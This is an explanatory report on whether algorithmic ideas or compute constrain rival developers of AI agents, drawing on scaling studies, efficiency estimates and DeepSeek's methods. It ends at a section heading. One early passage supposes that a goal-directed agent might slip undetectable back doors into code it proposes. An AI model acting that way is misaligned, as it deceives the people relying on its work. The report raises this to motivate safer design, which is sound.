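# Whether design ideas or compute limit rival builders of AI agents

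## The question and what a binding constraint is

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by choosing actions and using tools. Some researchers would like to first build a predictor, a system that estimates what is true or what would happen and pursues no goals of its own. People could then ask it how to design agents that stay safe. One worry is that the answers would also help other developers build powerful agents sooner. How much they would help depends on what those developers lack. A good answer could help a developer with poor methods a great deal, but it may help very little if the developer knows what to build and lacks compute (the amount of calculation available for experiments, training and running models).

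One such plan comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award and is now scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions and attaches probabilities to the answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a more formal version, the Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training rewards the Predictor for fitting a fixed body of data, never for what happens when people act on its answers.

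Bengio and colleagues planned from the start for the system to help design later ones. Under their 2025 proposal, it would speed up science, check the actions of untrusted agents, and serve as a research tool for building superintelligent AI more safely. Human scientists would use it to find out whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe and, if so, how. Bengio and colleagues would trust a predictor more than an agent for this work, because an agent with goals of its own might propose code with back doors that nobody can detect.

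Suppose researchers ask a predictor how to build a safe agent, get a good answer, and a rival developer obtains it. This report calls such an answer a design answer, meaning a predictor's statement about how to build or train an agent, or about which of several designs would work. The second kind may be more common in practice, because the Predictor of 2026 only gives probabilities for statements. A researcher who wants to know how to build something therefore has to supply candidate designs, or have other software propose them, and ask whether each one would work.

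In this case, the rival has the answer but not the predictor. Theft of the predictor would be a much bigger loss, because the thief could keep asking it questions. The thief could also turn it into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query, as Bengio and colleagues describe. The formal guarantees of 2026 don't protect against this, because they concern hidden goals inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave out both deliberate misuse by humans and the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. Their design includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above those of staying silent. Some design answers might therefore never be released, but the guardrail can't control who reads an answer after its release.

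### What goes into an agent, and who the rivals are

A design answer supplies ideas, and an agent takes more than ideas. The inputs are roughly these:

- Ideas: the architecture of the model, the training objective, the recipe for training. Their combined worth shows up as algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given quantity of compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability, so a method that halves the compute bill doubles the efficiency.
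- Compute, which developers count in operations (FLOP) or in chip-hours. Some of it goes to the final training run and some to serving users. Experiment compute is the part that goes to testing ideas.
- Data and training environments. A training environment is a simulated task with an automatic score, in which a model learns by trial and error. A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a shortcut that engineers call distillation.
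- Engineers, and with them know-how: the skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions convey only in part.
- The harness, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it step by step. Bengio and his colleagues call it scaffolding.

Rivals differ in which of these they already have, and most fall into three kinds. A compute-rich company has chips on the scale of the leading developers, whatever the quality of its methods. A compute-poor laboratory trains its own models with roughly a tenth or less of the leaders' compute. Its models usually reach a given level of capability later than the best model does, a delay called the frontier lag. A small group does not train a large model from scratch. It takes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, or rents access to a company's model, and works on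 the harness and perhaps some further training.

### When inputs multiply

A binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise a developer's output most, given what the developer already has. For example, a second oven helps a baker whose oven is full, but not one who has run out of flour. For AI development, the hard part is knowing how the inputs combine. Cunningham and colleagues consider labour, data and several uses of compute as possible bottlenecks. They argue that, in general, an input can hold the others back only to the extent that the inputs are complements, meaning that each is useful only in combination with the others.

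In the simplest model the inputs multiply. With A for algorithmic efficiency, C for compute and E for effective compute,

E = A × C.

Whitfill and Wu express effective compute as the same product in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes an innovation that acts as a twofold "compute multiplier". A developer that adopts it can spend $5 million to get a score on a coding task that used to cost $10 million, so A in the notation above has doubled.

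Suppose a leader has C = 10 and A = 1, and a compute-poor rival has C = 1 and A = 0.5. The leader's effective compute is 10 and the rival's is 0.5, a 20-fold gap. If the rival obtains a design answer that doubles its A, its effective compute rises to 1 and the gap falls to 10-fold.

Capability tends to rise with multiples of compute, as in Amodei's illustration of the scaling laws, where each tenfold increase in spending adds a similar step in performance. A logarithmic scale, on which every doubling counts the same, is therefore a better measure of the gap. A 20-fold gap is about 4.3 doublings. The answer cuts it to 10-fold, which removes one doubling, or about 23% of the gap (log 2 divided by log 20) rather than half. How many months a doubling is worth depends on how fast the field is moving.

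The other 77% of the gap is compute, which the rival can't close with methods borrowed from the leader. Once it has caught up on ideas, drawing level without more chips would require A = 10, ten times the leader's efficiency, and the leader would have to go without whatever produced that gain. The second condition is hard to meet. Amodei expects leading companies to adopt efficient methods that others discover, and to spend the savings on smarter models rather than on fewer chips. If the answer is new to both sides and both use it, the leader goes to 20 and the rival to 1, so the gap stays at 20-fold. In this model, an answer therefore narrows the gap only to the extent that it gives the rival something the leader already has or doesn't adopt.

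Debates about "ideas or compute" tend to overlook that, in the multiplication model, a one per cent increase in either A or C raises E by one per cent, for every developer and at every level. By that measure, neither input is ever the binding constraint. The inputs differ in how much the next doubling costs and how much room is left to increase them. Getting a design idea from a leak costs the rival almost nothing, while doubling a fleet of chips takes a great deal of money and, for some buyers, an export licence. But the rival can gain only one doubling by copying the leader's methods, whereas it would need more than three doublings to match the leader's compute.

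The model is also crude because it treats A as a single number that holds at every scale. Whitfill and Wu point out that algorithms that worked well for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, might be bad for GPT-4, its much larger successor. A rival with a tenth of the compute may get less, or more, from an idea than the laboratory that developed it.

### When inputs come in fixed proportion

The opposite extreme is a recipe in which one input is useless without a set amount of the other. Output is then the smaller of the two, once both are in the same units. Testing ideas can work like this. Say that a developer with algorithmic efficiency A comes up with 20A designs worth testing in a year, and that C units of compute are enough to test C of them. The number of designs tested is the smaller of 20A and C. (The 20 is an assumption, chosen to make compute the scarcer input for the rival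 in the example.)

The compute-poor rival has ten designs worth testing but only enough compute to test one. An answer that doubles A gives it twenty designs, but it can still test only one, so its output doesn't change. A compute-rich company with weak methods, say C = 10 and A = 0.25, has enough compute for ten tests but only five designs worth running. An answer that doubles A would double its output, from five tests to ten.

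| Developer | A | C | Inputs multiply: A × C | Fixed proportion: smaller of 20A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Compute-poor laboratory, before the answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Compute-poor laboratory, after | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compute-rich company, before the answer | 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Compute-rich company, after | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Fixed proportions imply only that one input binds at a time and that adding more of the other is wasted. The binding input need not be compute. If each unit of A yielded one design instead of twenty, the compute-poor laboratory would be short of ideas, and the same answer would double its output.

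The kind of answer the rival has also matters. If a laboratory already has ten untested designs, a list of further designs is worth nothing to it, but a reliable prediction of which of the ten will work is worth a lot. If only one works and the laboratory can test one a year, picking at random gives it a one-in-ten chance of success in the first year. A ranking it can trust lets it test the right one first, with no extra chips. Whitfill and Wu give this as the main reason for thinking that thought can replace compute, since researchers who choose and design their experiments more carefully can run fewer of them. They also set out the sceptics' reply that ideas eventually need testing in experiments that take a lot of compute. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal itself would use further experiments to decide between hypotheses about safe design, so even under that proposal, answers would not do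 away with testing.

Multiplication and fixed proportions are two points on a range that economists describe with one formula. For research compute K and the mental work of researchers L, Whitfill and Wu write research effort as

F = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 0, the inputs are needed in fixed proportion. At σ = 1, the formula multiplies them, each raised to a power. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one makes up for a shortage of the other. A design answer enters the formula as extra L because it is mental work that somebody else's predictor has already done.

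Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, by looking at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. When they measured compute in raw operations, they got σ = 2.58, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes. When they used the same data but measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, they got −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero means that compute and staff must be used in fixed proportions.

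Neither deserves much confidence. Having no direct figures for research compute, Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this comes close to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and it could leave the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, call the findings inconclusive. Later theory has not settled the matter by measurement either: *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a σ between 0 and 1 across research tasks. (It also uses "effective compute" for something else, the research work that AI systems running on a developer's chips can supply.)

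### Which rival, and which next step

With σ this uncertain, "ideas or compute" has no general answer, but it can still have one for a particular developer deciding what to do next. A compute-rich company with weak methods gains from a design answer whether inputs multiply or come in fixed proportion. A compute-poor laboratory gains something if inputs multiply, but possibly nothing if they come in fixed proportion, unless the answer saves it experiments. For a small group, what the design answer is about matters more than how inputs combine. A better objective for training a large model from scratch is of no direct use to a group that will never train one, but the group can write a better harness and try it on the model it already has.

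The constraint can differ between products within one organisation, as it does at LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit. Bengio believes he has the design. In spring 2026 he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a guardrail built from the predictor would need less compute than the agents it checks, since it specialises in predicting harm. He said the next step, an agent built on the same principles, would probably need a neural network and compute on a par with the state of the art, which LawZero could not manage. At the time it had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for more. For the first demonstrations he wanted more research engineers as well as more compute. An outsider who obtained the whole design would face the same shortages, except of anything they already had.

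When a developer relaxes one constraint, another can become binding. In the fixed-proportion case, the compute-rich company that doubled A from 0.25 to 0.5 now has ten designs and enough compute to test all ten. A second answer as good as the first would give it ten more designs, but it would have no compute left to test them.

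## What an algorithmic idea is worth in compute

In the product E = A × C, a good design idea raises A. Researchers measure the increase by how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) call this the compute-equivalent gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If the old method reaches some level of performance with C operations and the new one reaches it with C/f, the gain is f, and the idea has multiplied A by f.

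*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an early example from image recognition. By 2019, developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, with 44 times less computation, which means efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

Single ideas are usually worth much less than that. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Dario Amodei's rough guide to the compute multipliers that frontier companies discover: many of about 1.2, some of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10. Experiments on small models found gains of similar size. Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer (the 2017 architecture behind most current language models), changed one component at a time and measured how much more compute the altered model needed. A newer activation function reduced the compute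 needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and moving a normalisation step from after each block of the network to before it by 1.87. The choice between common learning-rate schedules made a difference of less than 5%.

These gains don't combine as simply as E = A × C suggests. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the improvements together, they measured a 1.33-fold loss, whereas multiplying the separate estimates gives 3.55-fold. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. A rival that adds a borrowed idea to its own recipe may likewise gain less than the multiplier measured elsewhere.

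The multiplier also covers more than design ideas. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer because much of the measured gain may come from better training data. A rival who learns from a design answer that better data would help still has to get the data.

### Compute and ideas in 809 models

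Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from everything else across the whole field. They collected training compute and benchmark scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted the regression

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε.

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the log-odds of that score, and c is the model's training compute. The term δ is the same for all models released in the same period and represents progress shared across the field. The term ν is the same for all models from one developer and is the "secret sauce" of the title. The term ε is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

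The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. An effect of size δ raises the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). For models released from mid-2024 to early 2025, the period effect is 0.692 relative to models from the first year of the data. Shared progress had therefore cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of about 7.5 (10^(0.692/0.789)).

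That estimate is less robust than it looks. The effect for the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, is 0.702, so the regression puts all of the shared gain before mid-2024. When Mertens and colleagues ran the regression on only the 122 models from major developers, the period effect shrank to the equivalent of about a 2.2-fold increase in compute and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

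Differences between developers are larger. The study estimates that Nvidia and Microsoft are about 61 times as efficient as the baseline, a group of small developers rather than the other leading companies. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory, is only 2.3 times as efficient as that group. The estimate for OpenAI is about tenfold, but its standard error is nearly as large as the effect, and the same is true for Anthropic and xAI. The study therefore can't show how much a rival would gain if the private methods of the leading closed laboratories leaked.

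An answer couldn't convey all of the secret sauce, either. Mertens and colleagues say it probably includes good datasets, "teacher" models and engineering skill. They calculate compute as six times a model's parameters times its training tokens (the word fragments it learned from), which leaves out any compute the developer used on the teacher. Epoch AI, for example, cites Microsoft's Phi models as a case of synthetic data raising efficiency, so some of Microsoft's 60-fold advantage may be compute that the formula didn't count.

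Even with developer and period held constant, a model at the 90th percentile turned compute into benchmark score 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of that spread reflects specialisation, and some reflects experiments that went well or badly. A company can therefore use the same knowledge to build two models whose efficiency differs by much more than a twofold or even tenfold improvement from a single idea.

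At the frontier, compute matters most. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They attribute 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's to compute, which is the basis for their headline figure of 80–90%. GPT-4.5 used almost 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. The extra compute added 2.9 to the log-odds of the score, shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the two developers' methods added 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3. So a rival with every shared idea from those two years, but no extra compute, would have gained about a quarter of what the leader gained from compute.

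The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, because the companies don't publish them. When Mertens and colleagues left these estimates out, the best late model became DeepSeek-V3, and the contribution of compute fell from 2.9 to 1.5 while that of shared progress stayed at 0.7. Compute still contributes more, but about twice as much as shared progress instead of four times. For the full set of 809 models, most of them far from the frontier, compute accounts for only 32% of the differences in score.

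The study's larger limitation for agents is that it excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to the study, adding the ten for which it had data makes frontier progress less dependent on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that every model that advanced the frontier of capability after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Epoch AI puts the gain from the first of them at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. The regression therefore leaves out one of the most valuable ideas of the period. MMLU-Pro also tests answers to questions, which gives little evidence about work over many steps. The worth of an idea depends on the test too. On a harder mathematics benchmark, shared progress rises to 11-fold and the spread between models to 186-fold.

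### Ideas that pay off at scale

The regression gives an idea the same multiplier for every developer, large or small. But the coefficients that Mertens and colleagues report separately for large and small models suggest that larger models gain more. They imply shared progress of about 50-fold for the larger half of the major developers' models and less than twofold for the smaller half. These estimates are imprecise because each half has only 61 models, and a direct test on the full data found no statistically significant change in the effect of compute over time.

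Gundlach and colleagues studied the same problem experimentally. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues could measure or find in the literature came to less than 100-fold at small scale. They suspected that the rest came from a few ideas whose value grows with compute.

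To test this, they trained families of small models of increasing size. One family used the modern Transformer, one used a Transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017, and one used the LSTM, the type of network that led the field before Transformers. For each family they fitted a power law,

loss above the floor = a × C^(−α),

where loss is the error in predicting text and the floor is the part of that error that no model can remove. A larger α means that error falls faster as compute grows. It came out at 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

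The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements that separate them are worth about the same at any scale. The LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. At an easy target the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, at a harder one 29 times, and at the compute budgets of 2017 the fitted curves put the advantage at about 77-fold. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the whole account looks like this:

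| Innovation | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a log scale | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% | Yes |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7-fold | 16% | Yes |
| Everything else counted | 2.6-fold | 12% | No |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% | |

The Chinchilla rule is close to a pure design idea, since anyone can state it in a sentence and following it requires no new chips or unusual skill. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put most of any increase in compute into a bigger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, showed that model size and training data should grow about equally.

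Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for what the switch is worth at each level of compute. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations it gives 3.7-fold. At a tenth of that compute it gives about 2.0-fold, and at a hundredth about 1.3-fold. A leader and a compute-poor laboratory could read the same sentence on the same day, and the leader would get nearly twice the multiplier. (The calculation assumes that developers had been following the 2020 rule, and for many models nobody outside knows.)

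The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with compute, by about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase, based on the fitted exponents. If such an idea is worth a tenfold increase in compute to a leader, it is worth about a fourfold increase to a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute.

This changes a result of the simple multiplication model, in which an idea that both sides adopt leaves the gap between them unchanged. If a leader has ten times its rival's compute and both train LSTMs, the rival's loss above the floor is 10^0.067 times the leader's, or 17% higher. If both switch to Transformers, it is 10^0.093 times the leader's, or 24% higher. The rival has improved in absolute terms and still needs ten times the chips to draw level, but the same shortage of chips now leaves it further behind in performance. Publishing an idea of this kind would widen the performance gap between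 compute-rich and compute-poor developers.

The ranking of the ideas is more reliable than the multipliers. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the paper, points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the conclusions rest on extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested their estimate by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the curve fixed at a compute level they had measured. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, compared with 3,360-fold before the change, but the two scale-dependent ideas remained the largest part of it in every case.

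Josephson and his colleagues reached a similar view with a different method, combining a literature review with tests on a model of 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any size together gave a 3.5-fold gain. They estimate that the Transformer architecture gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. They also describe multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that seemed to offer little when researchers tried it on small models in 2019 but became valuable once models grew. A laboratory that can run only small tests might therefore discard a good idea unless someone tells it that the idea works at scale.

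This evidence doesn't settle whether the same is true of ideas about agents. Gundlach and colleagues tested only the first stage of training, on large bodies of text, and only methods up to 2023. They say that gains from newer work on reinforcement learning, and on the software around agents, could also depend on scale, but they didn't test this.

They also warn against using past multipliers as a forecast. An imaginary series of ever larger modern models, all built with the same recipe, gains about 63% in efficiency every year when measured against the LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. A compute-poor laboratory in 2026 already uses Transformers and balances model size and training data, so it already has most of the 3,360-fold gain. The relevant baseline for a new design idea is therefore the laboratory's own current recipe.

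### Sixfold or sixtyfold a year

Another way to value an idea is by the time it saves. If the field doubles its efficiency every few months, a design idea that doubles a rival's efficiency gives it only what it might have had a few months later. The length of that head start depends on the field's rate of progress, and published estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten.

Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put many benchmarks on a single scale of capability and then assumed that

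capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

In this equation, k is how much a given multiple of compute adds to capability, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Isolating k requires models of different sizes built the same way. Three suitable families were available, all versions of Meta's Llama, and their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

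The plausible range is 1 to 50, and its width is mostly due to k. The first two Llama families imply fivefold and fourfold rates, and Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold rate. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the last figure but found no good reason to drop it. They also assume that progress is equally fast at all scales, because they lacked the data to test this. The experiments on LSTMs and Transformers give some reason to doubt that assumption.

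Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he measured how fast the least training compute any model had used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement of the data was about 60-fold. Rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. After taking other research into account, he arrived at an overall estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

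The two studies measure different things. The sixfold rate is meant to describe progress at the frontier, or how much the best models improve each year apart from their growth in compute. Scher measured catch-up, or how much less compute a follower needs to reach a level that somebody has already reached. A follower can train on the earlier model's outputs and knows from the start that the goal is attainable. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate, whereas Scher included them because followers will in practice use whatever models exist.

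Method also explains part of the difference. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same approach as Scher and got a median of about tenfold, with results ranging from twofold to 400-fold. They considered it unreliable.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of their co-authors, objected in the comments on Scher's post that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher recalculated without them. The average fell to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thinks the method overstates catch-up, because later developers train more heavily towards benchmarks and because reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. But he agreed that the older figure of about threefold a year was too low for catch-up. Despite their long argument about method, they made similar forecasts of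 how much the compute needed for one particular score would fall between September 2025 and September 2026. Scher's central guess implied a 20-fold fall and Shah's about 13-fold.

The table converts these rates into time.

| Estimate | Rate per year | Months for a twofold gain | Months for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, frontier | 6-fold | 4.6 | 15 |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10-fold | 3.6 | 12 |
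| Scher, catch-up, median | 16-fold | 3.0 | 10 |
| Scher, catch-up, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.0 | 7 |

The catch-up rates are the relevant ones for a follower. By Scher's figures, an answer that doubles a rival's efficiency saves it two or three months, if it would otherwise have kept up with the field. A rare idea that raises efficiency tenfold saves seven to ten months. At the bottom of his interval, where efficiency only doubles each year, an answer that doubles a rival's efficiency would save a full year, so a leaked answer is more valuable when progress elsewhere is slow.

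### Reaching old capabilities and new ones

A rival can gain from an idea without catching up with the leaders, because the leaders can use it too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of a rise in efficiency. Under the access effect, more developers can reach a capability that only the leaders used to have. Under the performance effect, the leaders use the same improvement to reach a new capability.

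In the earlier example, both sides adopted an idea that doubled their effective compute. The gap between them stayed the same, but the compute-poor rival's effective compute rose from 0.5 to 1. Suppose that an agent able to break into computer networks requires an effective compute of 1. The leader could build one long before the idea was discovered, but the rival can build one only after adopting it. Someone worried about how many developers can build such an agent would therefore have reason to keep the idea private, even though sharing it doesn't change who leads the field.

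Data from Mertens and colleagues suggest that algorithmic ideas do more to lower the compute needed for basic capability than to improve the best models. Besides the best models, they tracked the smallest ones able to score 15% on MMLU-Pro. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold in about two years, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 operations. That reduction alone would have lowered the log-odds of the score by 1.4, but shared progress raised them by 0.7 and developers' own methods by 0.8. At the frontier, developers' own methods had added only 0.3. If small developers are included, the required compute fell about 8,000-fold.

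The 8,000-fold figure seems to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that algorithms improved less than 100-fold at small scale over a decade. The most likely explanation is that the two studies count different things. Gundlach and colleagues held the training data fixed and trained no model on the outputs of another. The 8,000-fold figure includes gains from better data and teacher models, along with whatever luck produced the most efficient model in the sample. If that is right, small developers can reach older capabilities with little compute mostly because of data and other people's models, and an answer about architecture or training rules would add comparatively little.

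## What DeepSeek's efficiency gains show

DeepSeek provides the most detailed public test of how far better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that it judged comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported that training had cost $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. At the time, US export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. DeepSeek published its methods, so outsiders can check where the savings came from.

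### Four techniques and what each one saves

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer contains one large block that processes every token. V3 replaces most of these blocks with many small ones, called experts, in a design known as a mixture of experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model scores each expert for each token, sends the token to the few highest-scoring experts, and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Some shared experts process every token.

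The amount of arithmetic depends on how many parameters are in use, so processing a token takes about an eighteenth as much as it would in a model that used all 671 billion. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used all of them would probably perform better. The technique also saves no memory, because the chips still have to hold all the parameters, and tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts.

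If most tokens go to the same few experts, some chips sit idle while others fall behind. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a bias to each expert's score and used the bias only to choose experts. After every training step, the software lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised the bias of underused ones.

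Multi-head latent attention (MLA) saves memory when the model writes. To produce the next token, a Transformer looks back at two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value, and it keeps them in memory so that it doesn't have to compute them again. MLA stores one short vector c from which the model can rebuild both:

c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c.

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, k and v are the keys and values, and the W's are matrices the model learns in training. V3 has 128 attention heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. MLA stores 576, about 57 times fewer, including a short vector for the token's position. Storing less makes the model cheaper to serve and to improve by reinforcement learning, which requires it to write many long answers, but does little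 to reduce the cost of the main training run.

DeepSeek also did much of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit numbers developers had commonly used. An 8-bit number takes half the memory, and the chips can process it about twice as fast, so the same number of operations takes less time. With 8-bit numbers, rounding errors can accumulate and spoil the model, so DeepSeek mixed 8-bit arithmetic with more precise formats. According to DeepSeek, V3 was the first demonstration that this works for an extremely large model.

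R1's reasoning came from reinforcement learning, and the algorithm there was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The older standard method, PPO, trains a second model, the critic, to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. Training then strengthens answers that beat the estimate. The critic is often another copy of the model, which takes a lot of memory. It is also hard to train when only the last token of an answer earns a reward, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out. DeepSeek had already introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), almost a year before R1. GRPO has no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average score takes the place of the estimate:

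A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

G is the number of answers, r_i is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards. The advantage A_i determines how strongly training pushes the model towards answers like answer i, or away from them if A_i is negative.

For R1, G was 16. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, no answer stands out and the model learns nothing from the question. (In its later V3.2 model, DeepSeek dropped the division by the standard deviation.)

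GRPO cuts the copies of the model in memory from three to two, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), but developers usually have to generate far more answers per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying GRPO directly to V3's base model, with simple rules that based the reward on whether the final answer was correct or the code passed its tests, and whether the format was right. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

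### Where V3's saving came from

The formula 6ND, which Mertens and colleagues also used, estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D). In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters used for each token. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. For V3, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The table compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, and the two V4 models that DeepSeek released in 2026.

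| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (6ND) | Relative to V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.0 |

Llama and V3 trained on nearly the same number of tokens, but Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses. V3's mixture of experts therefore accounts for almost all of the difference in compute. V3 still did better than Llama in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek's other improvements and its data would have to explain why the cut in compute didn't make V3 worse.

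DeepSeek is the best-known case of efficiency with scarce compute, and its largest saving came from the mixture of experts, an idea that had been public for years. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* cites versions from 2017 and 2021 by researchers at Google. DeepSeek made the experts smaller, found a better way to balance the load, and got the design to run efficiently on the chips it had.

Those chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Pre-training, the long first stage on ordinary text, took 2.664 million chip-hours. Dividing the useful operations in that stage by the chip time gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per chip per second. Josephson cites 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama's training, and the same division also gives about 3.4 × 10^14. The hours DeepSeek reported are therefore plausible for a model of this size.

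V3's chips did no more useful work per second than Llama's, although 8-bit arithmetic should have made them faster. The extra speed probably made up for the slower links and the traffic between experts. DeepSeek's engineers also rearranged the training so that chips could calculate and communicate at the same time.

### What $5.6 million and $294,000 leave out

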